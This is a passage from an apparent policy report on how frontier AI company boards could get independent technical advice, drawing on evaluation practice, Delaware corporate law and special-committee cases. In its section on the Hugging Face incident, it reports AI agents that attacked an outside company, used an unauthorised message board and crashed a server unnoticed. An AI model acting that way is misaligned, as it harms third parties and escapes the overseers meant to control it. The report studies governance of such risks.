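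Advisers could specify the new test and watch the company's staff run it, rather than run it themselves. This is quicker than building a separate laboratory and keeps the model inside the company. But it depends on the skill and goodwill of the people whose work the adviser is checking, so an adviser with serious doubts about them would still want someone else to run the test.

**Private advice or a written opinion?** In a private conversation, an adviser may admit to a hunch that they would never put in a report. But conversations are easy to forget or to remember differently. With a written opinion, directors who go ahead despite a warning know that the warning is on file. The adviser knows this too, and may qualify every finding so heavily that the directors can't tell which qualifications matter. One compromise is a short written opinion that gives the main finding, the evidence for it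 and the most important doubt, followed by a private discussion. If management could reply in writing, the directors would also see where management and the adviser disagreed.

In most of these cases, the more demanding option is better for catching the faults in evaluation reports. Excluded runs and weak elicitation are hard to find without raw records and new tests, and an adviser can most easily spot a changed threshold if they were there before the change. A professor who works alone and reads the final report two days before a release would count as an "independent technical adviser", but would catch few of these problems.

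### Five people look at the same result

The imaginary model from the earlier example scored 66 per cent on a biology test, where 70 would have counted as a sign of danger. Its score had risen from 50 during the last week of work on the tools.

A board adviser would ask for the scores from every round and tell the directors that the testers had stopped while the score was still rising. An expert director would get the same briefing as the rest of the board, might think to ask about earlier rounds, and would then vote. Internal audit would check whether the testers had followed the company's rules, and might well find that they had. An external evaluator would test the model independently but might never learn how the company's own score had changed. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with continuing access, might see the score rising during testing but could report it only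 to the people allowed by the agreement with management.

| Role | Who hires them | Who receives the findings | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board adviser | The independent directors | The same directors | How far does the evidence support what management claims about this model? |
| Expert director | Whoever has the right to elect or appoint directors | The rest of the board, in discussion | Should the company go ahead? |
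| Internal audit | The company, as employees | The board, usually through its audit committee | Do the company's risk management processes work? |
| External evaluator | Usually management, by agreement | Management, and the public if the agreement allows | What can this model do, or do its safeguards hold? |
| Embedded evaluator | Usually management, by agreement | Management, and others if the agreement allows | What is happening inside the company over time, and does it match what the company says? |

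Internal audit is the closest of these to a board adviser, since both report to the directors. Schuett explains its role through the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the staff who provide the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line gives them expert help but also monitors and challenges them, much as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does when it reviews test results. Internal audit, the third line, takes no part in the company's core work and gives the board its own view of whether the first two lines are doing their jobs.

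An audit compares something with criteria fixed in advance. This works well for questions with definite answers, such as whether the testers used the version of the model that the policy requires. It works less well when the policy calls for "holistic judgment", or when the evidence is new and there is no agreed way to interpret it. For example, a process that followed every rule could have produced all three of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

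Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These findings are encouraging but limited, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and none of the studies examines a frontier AI developer. He also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. These warnings apply equally to board advisers.

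A company could add machine-learning experts to its internal audit team and ask the team to judge individual models as well as processes. The team's role would then differ little from an independent adviser's, and a board that already had a strong audit team might sensibly start there. But the auditors would still be company employees who might later move to another department, and some directors might want an expert with no career to advance inside the company. If a board had both, the auditors could confirm that the test records were complete, and the adviser could concentrate on interpreting them.

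External evaluators have a different kind of independence. They have their own reputations and often their own research programmes, and some can publish what they find. Schuett counts METR as an auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned it to evaluate their models, although METR regards itself as a research organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, discusses outside audits that would also give people beyond the company a reason to trust or doubt its claims. A board adviser would not do this, because the advice is for the directors, and outsiders may never find out if the directors ignore it.

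### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to this whether or not its competitors followed. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI named its four partner organisations in November.

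These evaluators may make board advisers less necessary because they already work on site, have the technical skill, and can follow a model for months. METR's work at Anthropic from August to October shows that such a team can reach conclusions management may not welcome, since one METR researcher took the results to mean that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold.

But both pledges are commitments by chief executives, and the evaluators' access depends on agreements with the companies. An evaluator can investigate whether a particular safeguard works if the agreement covers that question. A director with a different question has no right to the evaluator's time unless the agreement grants one. Apollo Research's pre-approved list of contacts at OpenAI shows how much such details can matter.

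Boards could change this without hiring anyone. They could insist that embedded evaluators meet the safety committee without managers present, share findings with the committee and management at the same time, and spend part of their time on questions the directors choose. The evaluators would then do much of a board adviser's work at little extra cost.

Embedded evaluators would not do all of an adviser's job, because they have more than one audience. An organisation that hopes to publish its findings, keep its access and work with several competing companies has to consider all of these aims when it decides what to tell a board. It may also have designed some of the tests the board needs advice on. Directors who want to know whether METR's method suits their model, for example, should be able to ask someone other than METR.

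### Would directors simply defer to the expert?

Instead of hiring an adviser, a company could put an expert on the board. Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, describe possible drawbacks in *Board Oversight of AI*, which they wrote for companies in general. They point out that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the other qualities a director needs, and that many who do have investments in AI companies or commercial ties to suppliers. They also doubt that many companies depend on AI heavily enough to need a specialist director, though that doubt plainly does not apply to frontier AI developers.

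Gesser and colleagues' most interesting objection is that the other directors may defer to the expert, stop challenging management themselves and lose their incentive to learn about AI. For example, if Nicole Seligman, a lawyer on OpenAI's committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who also sits on it, disagreed about whether testers had tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, most people in the room would expect Kolter to be right. There is no public evidence that the committee works this way, and Gesser and colleagues do not think the danger should stop a company from appointing a good candidate.

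Another option is for directors to rely on management and outside experts. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law says that directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees or outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's competence, and the company, or someone acting for it, must have selected any outside expert with reasonable care. Such reliance gives directors a defence if shareholders sue them for carelessness.

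This law permits boards to get independent advice but gives them little reason to want it. It protects directors who rely on the company's chief technology officer as well as those who rely on an outside scientist. A cautious director might even prefer not to hire an adviser, because good faith is easy to show when the only report is a reassuring one from management, and probably harder to show once an expert has written that the report is wrong.

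The deference objection applies to advisers too. A director who can't judge an argument about test design will tend to believe whoever seems to know most, including an adviser the board chose for their expertise. The legal protection may strengthen this tendency, because directors take less legal risk by following an expert than by overruling one. An adviser who is wrong, or who has come to share management's view, could then do more harm than having no adviser, because directors would treat the adviser's agreement with management as independent confirmation.

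Deference is still somewhat less of a problem with an adviser than with an expert director. An adviser has no vote and does not need to get along with the directors for years as an equal. The board can replace an adviser more easily than it can remove a director, and can ask for a second opinion without insulting a colleague. Directors already defer to others, mostly to the managers who want to release the model. Deferring instead to an adviser without that interest would be an improvement, provided the adviser has examined the evidence.

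How the adviser presents the advice also matters. If the adviser says only "I recommend release", the directors may simply agree and move on. If the adviser says "The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which fits a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and your threshold is 50", the directors have the facts but must still decide whether that is safe enough. The board could also have the adviser and the head of testing discuss the result in front of the directors. Directors who could not have found the weak point in a report themselves can often tell which expert has failed to answer a question when the two argue about it.

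This requires directors who know enough to follow the discussion. Gesser and colleagues want every director to have a basic understanding of AI, and an adviser could teach some of it between releases, when there is no deadline. Directors who hired an adviser to avoid learning about AI themselves would defer to the adviser in the way the lawyers warn about.

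## What can AI companies' boards do now, and what do they do?

The boards of AI companies can already hire technical advisers under current law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, so the board can decide to pay for expert advice. The law also protects directors who rely on outside experts, which would make little sense if boards could not hire them.

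Under section 141(c) of Delaware's corporation law, a committee, unlike the full board, has only the powers that the board gives it in a resolution or in the company's bylaws. Boards usually set these powers out in a charter, and many charters let the committee hire advisers at the company's expense without asking management. If a safety committee's charter doesn't include this power, it has to ask the full board, which usually includes the chief executive.

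Section 220 of the same law also gives directors the right to inspect the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to their job, and a court can enforce this right. A director could use it to ask for the raw logs of a biology test, but would then need someone to interpret them.

### A right to advisers on the accounts

US law guarantees audit committees at listed companies the power to hire advisers and the money to pay them. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, adopted Exchange Act Rule 10A-3 the following year. Under this rule, the audit committee must have the authority to hire independent lawyers and "other advisers, as it determines necessary to carry out its duties". The company must pay for them, and the committee decides how much funding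 is appropriate, so executives can neither veto an adviser nor refuse to pay.

This right probably doesn't extend to model safety. An audit committee mainly oversees the accounts, financial reporting and the outside audit. A dangerous model can affect all three, since an attack like the one on Hugging Face can lead to lawsuits that cost the company money. An audit committee might then hire a security expert to estimate the possible liability. But that expert would advise on the company's accounts, probably after the harm, and not on whether the testers had tried hard enough before a release.

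A board could give its audit committee the job of overseeing AI safety. The committee's lawyers could then argue that advice on capability evaluations is necessary for "its duties". A separate safety committee could not make this argument, because the rule covers only audit committees. Creating a dedicated safety committee may therefore move safety oversight from a committee with a guaranteed right to advisers to one without that right. The board can fix this by copying the rule's provisions on hiring and funding advisers into the safety committee's charter.

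Rule 10C-1 gives the compensation committees of most listed companies a similar right to advisers on the chief executive's pay. No US rule guarantees directors independent advice on whether a model could help someone make a virus.

### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a share offering and private placement raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Rule 10A-3 now applies to the company, so its audit committee has a legal right to hire advisers at the company's expense.

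The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of Nasdaq's other governance rules. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of the chief executive, on the committee that nominates directors. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, so that committee keeps its right to advisers.

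The listing gave no such right to the board's safety and risk committee. At the time of the October filing, the committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis, so he will be used to weighing evidence from clinical trials. Liddell has been finance chief of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and a White House deputy chief of staff, according to Anthropic. Neither man made his career in machine learning. They could probably follow a good explanation of an evaluation report, but would be unlikely to notice themselves that the testers had used a weak set-up.

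This committee's charter may give it a right to advisers. KSL's report on the filing does not mention such a right, and Anthropic has not announced that the committee has hired any advisers.

Outside shareholders could not force Anthropic to give the safety committee its own expert. They would have to persuade the people who control the company, because the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the vote and public shareholders cannot outvote either them or the trust (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

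### The experts OpenAI promised in 2024

OpenAI came close to giving its directors outside experts in May 2024, when its board formed the Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. The company said it would "retain and consult" outside experts to support this work, and named two former cybersecurity officials, John Carlin and Rob Joyce, who was already advising it on security (OpenAI, 2024).

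Under this wording, the company would hire the experts, not the committee. This mattered little at the time, because management was also on the committee. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of the team that tested for catastrophic risks. Anything the experts said in a committee meeting would have reached the people whose work the committee was reviewing. The two named experts were known for their work on security, which would help with protecting a model from theft but less with judging a biology evaluation.

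The newsletter Data Phoenix observed at the time that OpenAI had released few details about the number of experts or their influence. The committee's recommendations, which OpenAI published that September, do not mention Joyce, Carlin or any continuing advisers. The two men may have influenced the proposals on security, such as restricting which employees could see which information and adding staff to the round-the-clock security teams. But there is no public record of what they advised or whether the committee followed their advice.

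The September changes removed Altman and the other executives from the committee and made Zico Kolter its chair, which made it far more independent of management. But OpenAI's leading technical staff were no longer automatically present, so the part-time directors had only one expert in machine learning and briefings from the company.

### What the California memorandum provides

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, and each obtained commitments from OpenAI before agreeing not to object.

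Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Directors may not consider shareholders' profits when they decide these matters. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, which is more formal power over a product than most board committees have.

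The memorandum explicitly gives only the Attorney General a right to hire experts. The Attorney General's office may retain them to help review certain major transactions, such as a change in who controls the company, and the nonprofit must pay the reasonable cost. These experts would work for the state on corporate deals rather than examine models for the committee.

Delaware's Attorney General had already hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both states saw the value of independent expertise for their own reviews of OpenAI's transactions, but neither required OpenAI to guarantee such expertise for the directors who review its models.

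The committee could still get help through another provision. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models and research. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Kolter could therefore ask for an engineer to rerun a test with a stronger set-up, and management would find it hard to refuse. But the engineer would still work for OpenAI and might be checking the work of a future manager.

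The nonprofit could instead hire an outside expert and use this provision to get them access to models and staff. The memorandum does not rule this out, though any access to research must protect the value of OpenAI's intellectual property. The nonprofit can also afford an expert. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, puts the nonprofit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion and reports that the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year.

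Kolter's right to information is limited. As chair, he can attend the company's board meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, as well as anything else they are given about AI safety. But if management leaves something out of the directors' briefing, he will not receive it either. Because he is a director of the nonprofit, not the company, he probably could not use section 220 directly to inspect the company's records.

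OpenAI has not published two other documents that could settle whether the committee may hire its own advisers: the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers, and the contract that gives it the approval right.

### How OpenAI's committee has used its powers

Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's case against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said that on many other occasions, its requests for more information before its final review had held up a release, and that nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public does not know which models the committee asked to delay or why.

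The testimony shows that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. It also suggests that the briefings often lacked something the directors needed, and that at least one person on the committee noticed. Kolter's expertise may explain why the gaps were noticed. A committee without a machine-learning expert might have accepted the same briefings and let the models be released on time.

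Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the same trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, and he indicated that it did not. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer was about research staff, so it does not rule out a consultant who occasionally advises the committee, but it suggests that in the spring of 2026 he did not see technical safety work as the nonprofit's job.

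Paul Christiano joined the committee as its second expert in September 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI aligned with human interests, and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he sits on its board and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet OpenAI's commitment to have a second director who serves only on the foundation's board.

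Christiano is unlikely to defer to management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4 per cent risk over the next year, and 15 per cent over three years, that a rapid acceleration in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable, and that he hoped to bring expertise to the committee.

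With two experts, the other directors have less reason to defer to just one. If Kolter and Christiano disagreed about a test, their colleagues would at least learn that the evidence was open to dispute. But both men must also vote on the outcome as directors, and both have other jobs. Christiano has remained an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

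Appointing directors who understand evaluations may make a separate adviser more useful, because those directors can give the adviser precise instructions. Kolter could ask whether a biology score was still rising when testing stopped, and would know whether the answer made sense. A committee of lawyers and executives might only be able to ask whether the model was safe.

### Who reviewed the Hugging Face attack?

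OpenAI's directors had good reason to want independent experts in July 2026, after the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's managers noticing. Outside experts investigated the attack, but OpenAI chose them.

OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done in OpenAI's network and elsewhere. It also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. Their work informed OpenAI's analysis, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR and Redwood also published an independent report, which OpenAI's directors could read.

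This openness is an advantage over private advice to a board, since management could not hide an unwelcome finding. But OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The analysis of that one week ran to 91 pages, so there was a practical case for a narrow investigation.

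Many of the decisions that the directors most needed to understand came before the period that METR and Redwood examined. According to a timeline that Not For Private Gain compiled from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, the agents began using an unauthorised message board in May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and after a repair OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, the day METR and Redwood's period began. They examined how the agents carried out the attack, but not why people at OpenAI had decided to continue.

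OpenAI has not hidden these earlier events, and its own report may explain some of the decisions. But an adviser hired by the committee could have examined them independently. For example, the directors could have asked who knew about the message board in May and whether anyone had proposed stopping the tests.

OpenAI (2026) described its review as taking place "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". This could mean that the committee approved the questions and met the investigators alone, or that it received a briefing at the end, and public accounts do not show which. They also do not show that the committee commissioned its own investigation, or that any of the three organisations reported to it separately from management.

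### Anthropic's trust and its outside reviewers

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the clearest right to independent expertise. Its five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's experts draft the report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do about training and release. They send the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust only after making these decisions.

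The board and the trust must approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. In other cases, the policy gives the directors the evidence but no vote, although they could still use their general authority to stop a release. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has an explicit right of approval.

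In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report, according to Anthropic (2026). The review can be public or private, and the trust must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and have no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. They see the report with almost nothing removed.

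This is probably the closest published equivalent to an independent technical adviser at a frontier AI company. If the trustees doubted a biology assessment, they could have an expert examine it and report to them privately. But the arrangement is weaker in four ways than the board adviser described in this proposal.

Anthropic selects the reviewers. The trust can reject a candidate it considers too friendly to the company, but the policy does not let it nominate one the company would rather avoid.

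The reviewers also work mainly from the risk report. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, but does not promise them raw test logs or new tests. Like any adviser who only reads reports, they would probably miss a weak test set-up.

The review can easily come too late to affect a release. If the chief executive approves a report on 1 March and sends it to the trust the same day, Anthropic has a week to pass it to the reviewers. They then have 30 days to comment, so their findings may not arrive until 7 April. By then, customers could have been using a new model for more than a month. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust consider the report, which would solve much of the problem.

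Finally, the policy lets only the trust request a review, though Anthropic must consult the board about reviewers. Narasimhan and Liddell would have to ask the trustees to request one, or persuade the full board to hire someone. The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors, which is a slow way to influence an imminent release.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review, even if no one requests it, when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information that matters to the overall risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the threshold "a very high bar". Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed it, so the disagreement over whether AI has already brought a "dramatic acceleration" in its research also bears on whether it must bring in a reviewer.

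The directors have one source of information that can bypass the executives. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the board receives a summary every quarter. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. This channel protects the directors better against lies from executives than against true but misleading statements.

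The blogger thezvi read Anthropic's filing and concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' power to request reviews partly addresses this criticism, because it lets them draw on expertise they lack. But it is not publicly known whether they have used this power.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft are listed companies, as is SpaceX, which now includes xAI and went public in June 2026. The audit committees of all four can therefore hire advisers under Rule 10A-3. As at Anthropic, this power does not guarantee that anyone gets independent advice on whether to release a model.

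AI companies' safety frameworks have focused mainly on management. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sent plans for dealing with a dangerous model to internal councils, and Microsoft's left the final decision on release to executives or their delegates. A December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues, which covered governance and three other areas, gave twelve companies overall scores of 8 to 35 per cent. A low score shows that a company has promised little in writing, but the scores don't measure whether directors seek outside advice privately.

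The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed on 29 September 2026, gives board committees a larger role. Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four layers of controls and audits.

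First, each company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. In the fourth layer, an independent board committee receives reports from all these groups and ensures that the company fixes any problems they find. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's wording, which does not mention advisers for the committee.

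The fourth layer would still be an improvement for many boards. At OpenAI, for example, outside experts' opinions can stop at the Safety Advisory Group without reaching the board. Under the Accord, outside auditors' reports should reach the committee.

But more reports also give the committee more to interpret. Suppose the internal team reports that the monitoring works, while the outside auditor finds that it misses one attack in ten. Management replies that the auditor's test was unrealistic and proposes a small repair. The directors have to decide who is right and whether the repair is enough, and every expert before them has a stake in the answer. An adviser who took no part in the original work would be especially useful here.

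The committee may also have little say over the auditor. The company commits to working with one, but the Accord does not specify that the directors choose it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or required testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the fourth layer with three directors who read reports from an auditor that management chose.

### No adviser, or none disclosed?

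None of these companies has publicly named a technical expert who was hired by its directors and answers only to them. Some may have one anyway, because companies don't have to announce such an appointment. Listed companies must disclose the role of consultants who help set executives' pay, but no equivalent rule covers experts who advise directors on model safety. A board may also prefer not to announce an appointment, since doing so could suggest that it lacks confidence in the company's own scientists.

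The evidence that a board lacks a technical adviser is strongest for OpenAI. Its chair has testified about the nonprofit's lack of safety research staff, and critics who looked for oversight staff found none. Both facts suggest that there was no permanent technical team in mid-2026, but they are much weaker evidence that the committee had no consultant it called a few times a year. They also predate Christiano's arrival.

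Anthropic's trust has a documented right to outside reviewers, but that doesn't show that it has used them, and a private review might never become public. For Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, there is too little public information to draw a conclusion either way.

Companies could clear up much of this without revealing secrets by publishing the part of the safety committee's charter that deals with advisers and stating each year how much the committee spent on them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include similar information in its first annual report on its mission, including figures for the money, staff and access to technology that the committee receives. With those figures, outsiders could at least tell whether a committee had the means, as well as the authority, to question management's experts.

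## What do special committees and independent counsel show?

Company directors have long hired their own experts to check what powerful insiders tell them. They do so most often in deals with a controlling shareholder, a person or company with enough votes to dominate the board. If the controlling shareholder sells the company a business, it gains from a high price at the other shareholders' expense. The directors it put on the board can hardly bargain against it. Boards usually respond by forming a special committee, a temporary group of independent directors who consider the deal with the help of bankers and lawyers.

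Many of these deals end up in the Delaware courts. Judges there have traditionally applied the "entire fairness" test, under which the controlling shareholder must prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair. If a well-functioning committee approved the deal, the burden of proof moves to the shareholders who are suing. Judges have therefore had to decide what makes a committee well-functioning, and they examine, among other things, who chose its advisers.

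### Advisers with ties to the seller

In 1991 the investor Harold Simmons controlled both Tremont, a titanium producer, and Valhi, a holding company. Valhi wanted to sell 15 per cent of NL Industries, a chemicals company, before the end of the year, partly to save $11.8 million in tax. The bank Salomon Brothers warned Valhi that outside buyers would want at least 20 per cent off the market price. Valhi instead offered the shares to Tremont, which had $100 million to invest.

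Tremont formed a committee of three outside directors. Its chairman, Avy Stein, had earned $10,000 a month and $325,000 in bonuses as a consultant to NL. The committee hired a bank he recommended, which had ties to his employer and whose parent had earned large fees from Simmons's companies. The general counsel of both Tremont and NL suggested the committee's lawyer and checked whether that lawyer had conflicts of interest.

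The bank valued NL's shares at $13 to $20 each and relied on NL's own forecast of the price of titanium dioxide, the white pigment NL made. One director asked for an independent forecast from a consultant, but the committee voted before reading it. Tremont paid $11.75 a share, about 8 per cent below that day's market price.

In *Kahn v. Tremont Corp* (1997), three of the five Delaware Supreme Court judges ruled that the committee had been neither independent nor well informed, so Simmons's side still had to prove that the deal was fair. They thought the way the committee got its advisers, and the advice they gave, cast serious doubt on its work, even without a finding that the bank had lied. The trial judge had also been uneasy about the advisers, because experts can easily sway well-meaning directors who don't know the subject, but he concluded that these advisers had done their job. The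 two dissenting judges would have accepted his conclusion.

Valhi had not told the committee about Salomon's warning. The court held that Valhi didn't have to, because a seller need not reveal the weakness of its position. It held that the real issue was whether an informed committee should have discovered the need for a discount itself. An AI company's managers have much less excuse for silence, because they work for the company the directors oversee. But directors who wait for managers to volunteer a weakness in a test may never hear of it.

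Reading the consultant's report might not have saved Tremont. The consultant appeared to agree with NL's forecast, which proved far too optimistic, and NL lost $76 million in 1992. Independent experts can share a common mistake in their field. If most researchers underestimate how much a model's score would improve with better tools, an adviser with no ties to management may underestimate it too.

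### Good advisers and a bad deal

The committee in the Southern Peru case chose its advisers freely and still accepted a terrible deal. In 2004 the mining group Grupo México held 63 per cent of the votes in Southern Peru, a copper company listed in New York. Grupo México proposed that Southern Peru buy Minera, a struggling Mexican mining company it owned almost entirely, and asked for about $3.1 billion in Southern Peru shares.

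The committee hired the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the law firm Latham & Watkins. It also picked a mining consultant from a list Goldman suggested. The consultant visited Minera's mines and revised the forecasts by Minera's managers. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Americas Mining Corporation v. Theriault* (2012), Goldman's first presentation valued Minera as follows.

| Forecasts used | Other assumptions | Value of Minera |
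|---|---|---|
| Minera's managers' own | The most favourable in Goldman's range | $3.05 billion |
| Revised by the consultant | The most favourable in Goldman's range | $2.41 billion |
| Revised by the consultant | Middle of Goldman's range | $1.7 billion |

The consultant's site visits had lowered the most favourable estimate by more than $600 million. Goldman also compared the two sides of the deal and found that Southern Peru would give shares worth $3.1 billion for a company worth no more than $1.7 billion, so the directors now had enough information to refuse.

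Instead, they turned to the value of Southern Peru's own shares. Goldman applied the same method to Southern Peru and estimated its value at $2.06 billion, although the stock market valued it at $3.19 billion. If the shares were worth less than their market price, paying with them was cheaper than it looked. One committee member testified that this had "somewhat comforted" the committee. Goldman never repeated the side-by-side comparison, and its later presentations dealt mainly with how many shares would be a fair exchange. In October 2004 Goldman gave its written opinion that the deal was fair, and the committee approved it.

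The trial judge found that the committee had fallen into a "controlled mindset", in which it let Grupo México set the terms and looked for ways to justify them. Its formal instructions may have contributed, since they told it to "evaluate" the deal and did not expressly let it negotiate or look for alternatives. The judge valued Minera at $2.4 billion and ordered the defendants to pay the $1.347 billion that Southern Peru had overpaid, which came to $2.03 billion with interest. The Supreme Court upheld the award. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms $2 Billion Damages Award for Controlling Stockholder Transaction* (2012) describes the ruling as treating the committee's competent members and top-tier advisers as secondary to its mindset.

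A discussion of model safety could shift in a similar way. Suppose an adviser tells the directors that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and management replies with the marginal-risk argument that a competitor's model can already do this. The argument may be right, just as it can be right to value two mining companies by the same method. But the directors are now asking whether the model is more dangerous than its rivals, rather than whether it is dangerous. An adviser could make this change harder to miss by repeating the answer to the original question in every later briefing.

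The committee also relied on advice that had gone out of date. Shareholders voted on the deal five months after Goldman gave its opinion. By then, Southern Peru's 2004 operating profit had turned out to be 37 per cent higher than the figure Goldman had used, while Minera's was slightly lower than the figure used for it. One director phoned Goldman to ask whether the deal was still fair, but the committee never asked for a new analysis. A safety opinion can go out of date much faster, because developers may keep training a model or give it better tools after the tests.

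### Free choice and the power to refuse

In 2011 Ronald Perelman's holding company, MacAndrews & Forbes, owned 43 per cent of M&F Worldwide and offered to buy the rest for $24 a share. It promised from the start not to proceed unless both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders agreed.

The committee interviewed four banks and hired Evercore. Its law firm, Willkie Farr & Gallagher, had recently represented another committee of the company's independent directors. Anyone who worked for both companies had to stay out of the process, even executives who normally checked the company's forecasts. Evercore asked for new forecasts, valued the company in several ways and looked for other possible buyers. The committee rejected an offer of $24, asked for $30 and eventually agreed to $25.

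In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court applied a much lighter form of review to deals that follow this process. Under the "business judgment rule", a court leaves a deal alone unless no rational person could have thought it good for the shareholders. The court set six conditions for this treatment, one of which is that the committee must be free to choose its own advisers and "to say no definitively". The Southern Peru case shows why a committee needs both powers. Good advice is of little use to directors who think their task is to find acceptable terms for a deal that will happen anyway.

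All this work raised the offer by only a dollar, or 4 per cent. The opening bid may already have been generous, since the shares had closed at $16.96 before it. Perelman may also have bid more because he knew he would face an independent committee and a shareholder vote. Advisers can affect what insiders propose, and AI testers may likewise prepare a better test if they expect an expert to read their logs. But Evercore's valuations ranged from $15 to $45 a share, so only a very poor offer would have fallen below them. A safety adviser who reports an equally wide range of possible risk will rarely give directors a clear reason to refuse.

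Freely chosen advisers can also have conflicts of interest. When the ambulance company Rural/Metro put itself up for sale, its directors relied on RBC Capital Markets, which hoped to earn fees by lending to the buyer. The trial judge held RBC liable for its part in the directors' breach of duty and ordered it to pay $75.8 million, 83 per cent of the shareholders' loss. The Delaware Supreme Court's *RBC Capital Markets Opinion* upheld the ruling in 2015. For an AI board, the equivalent would be an adviser who hopes to sell the company testing services after the release.

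### What the 2025 statute changed

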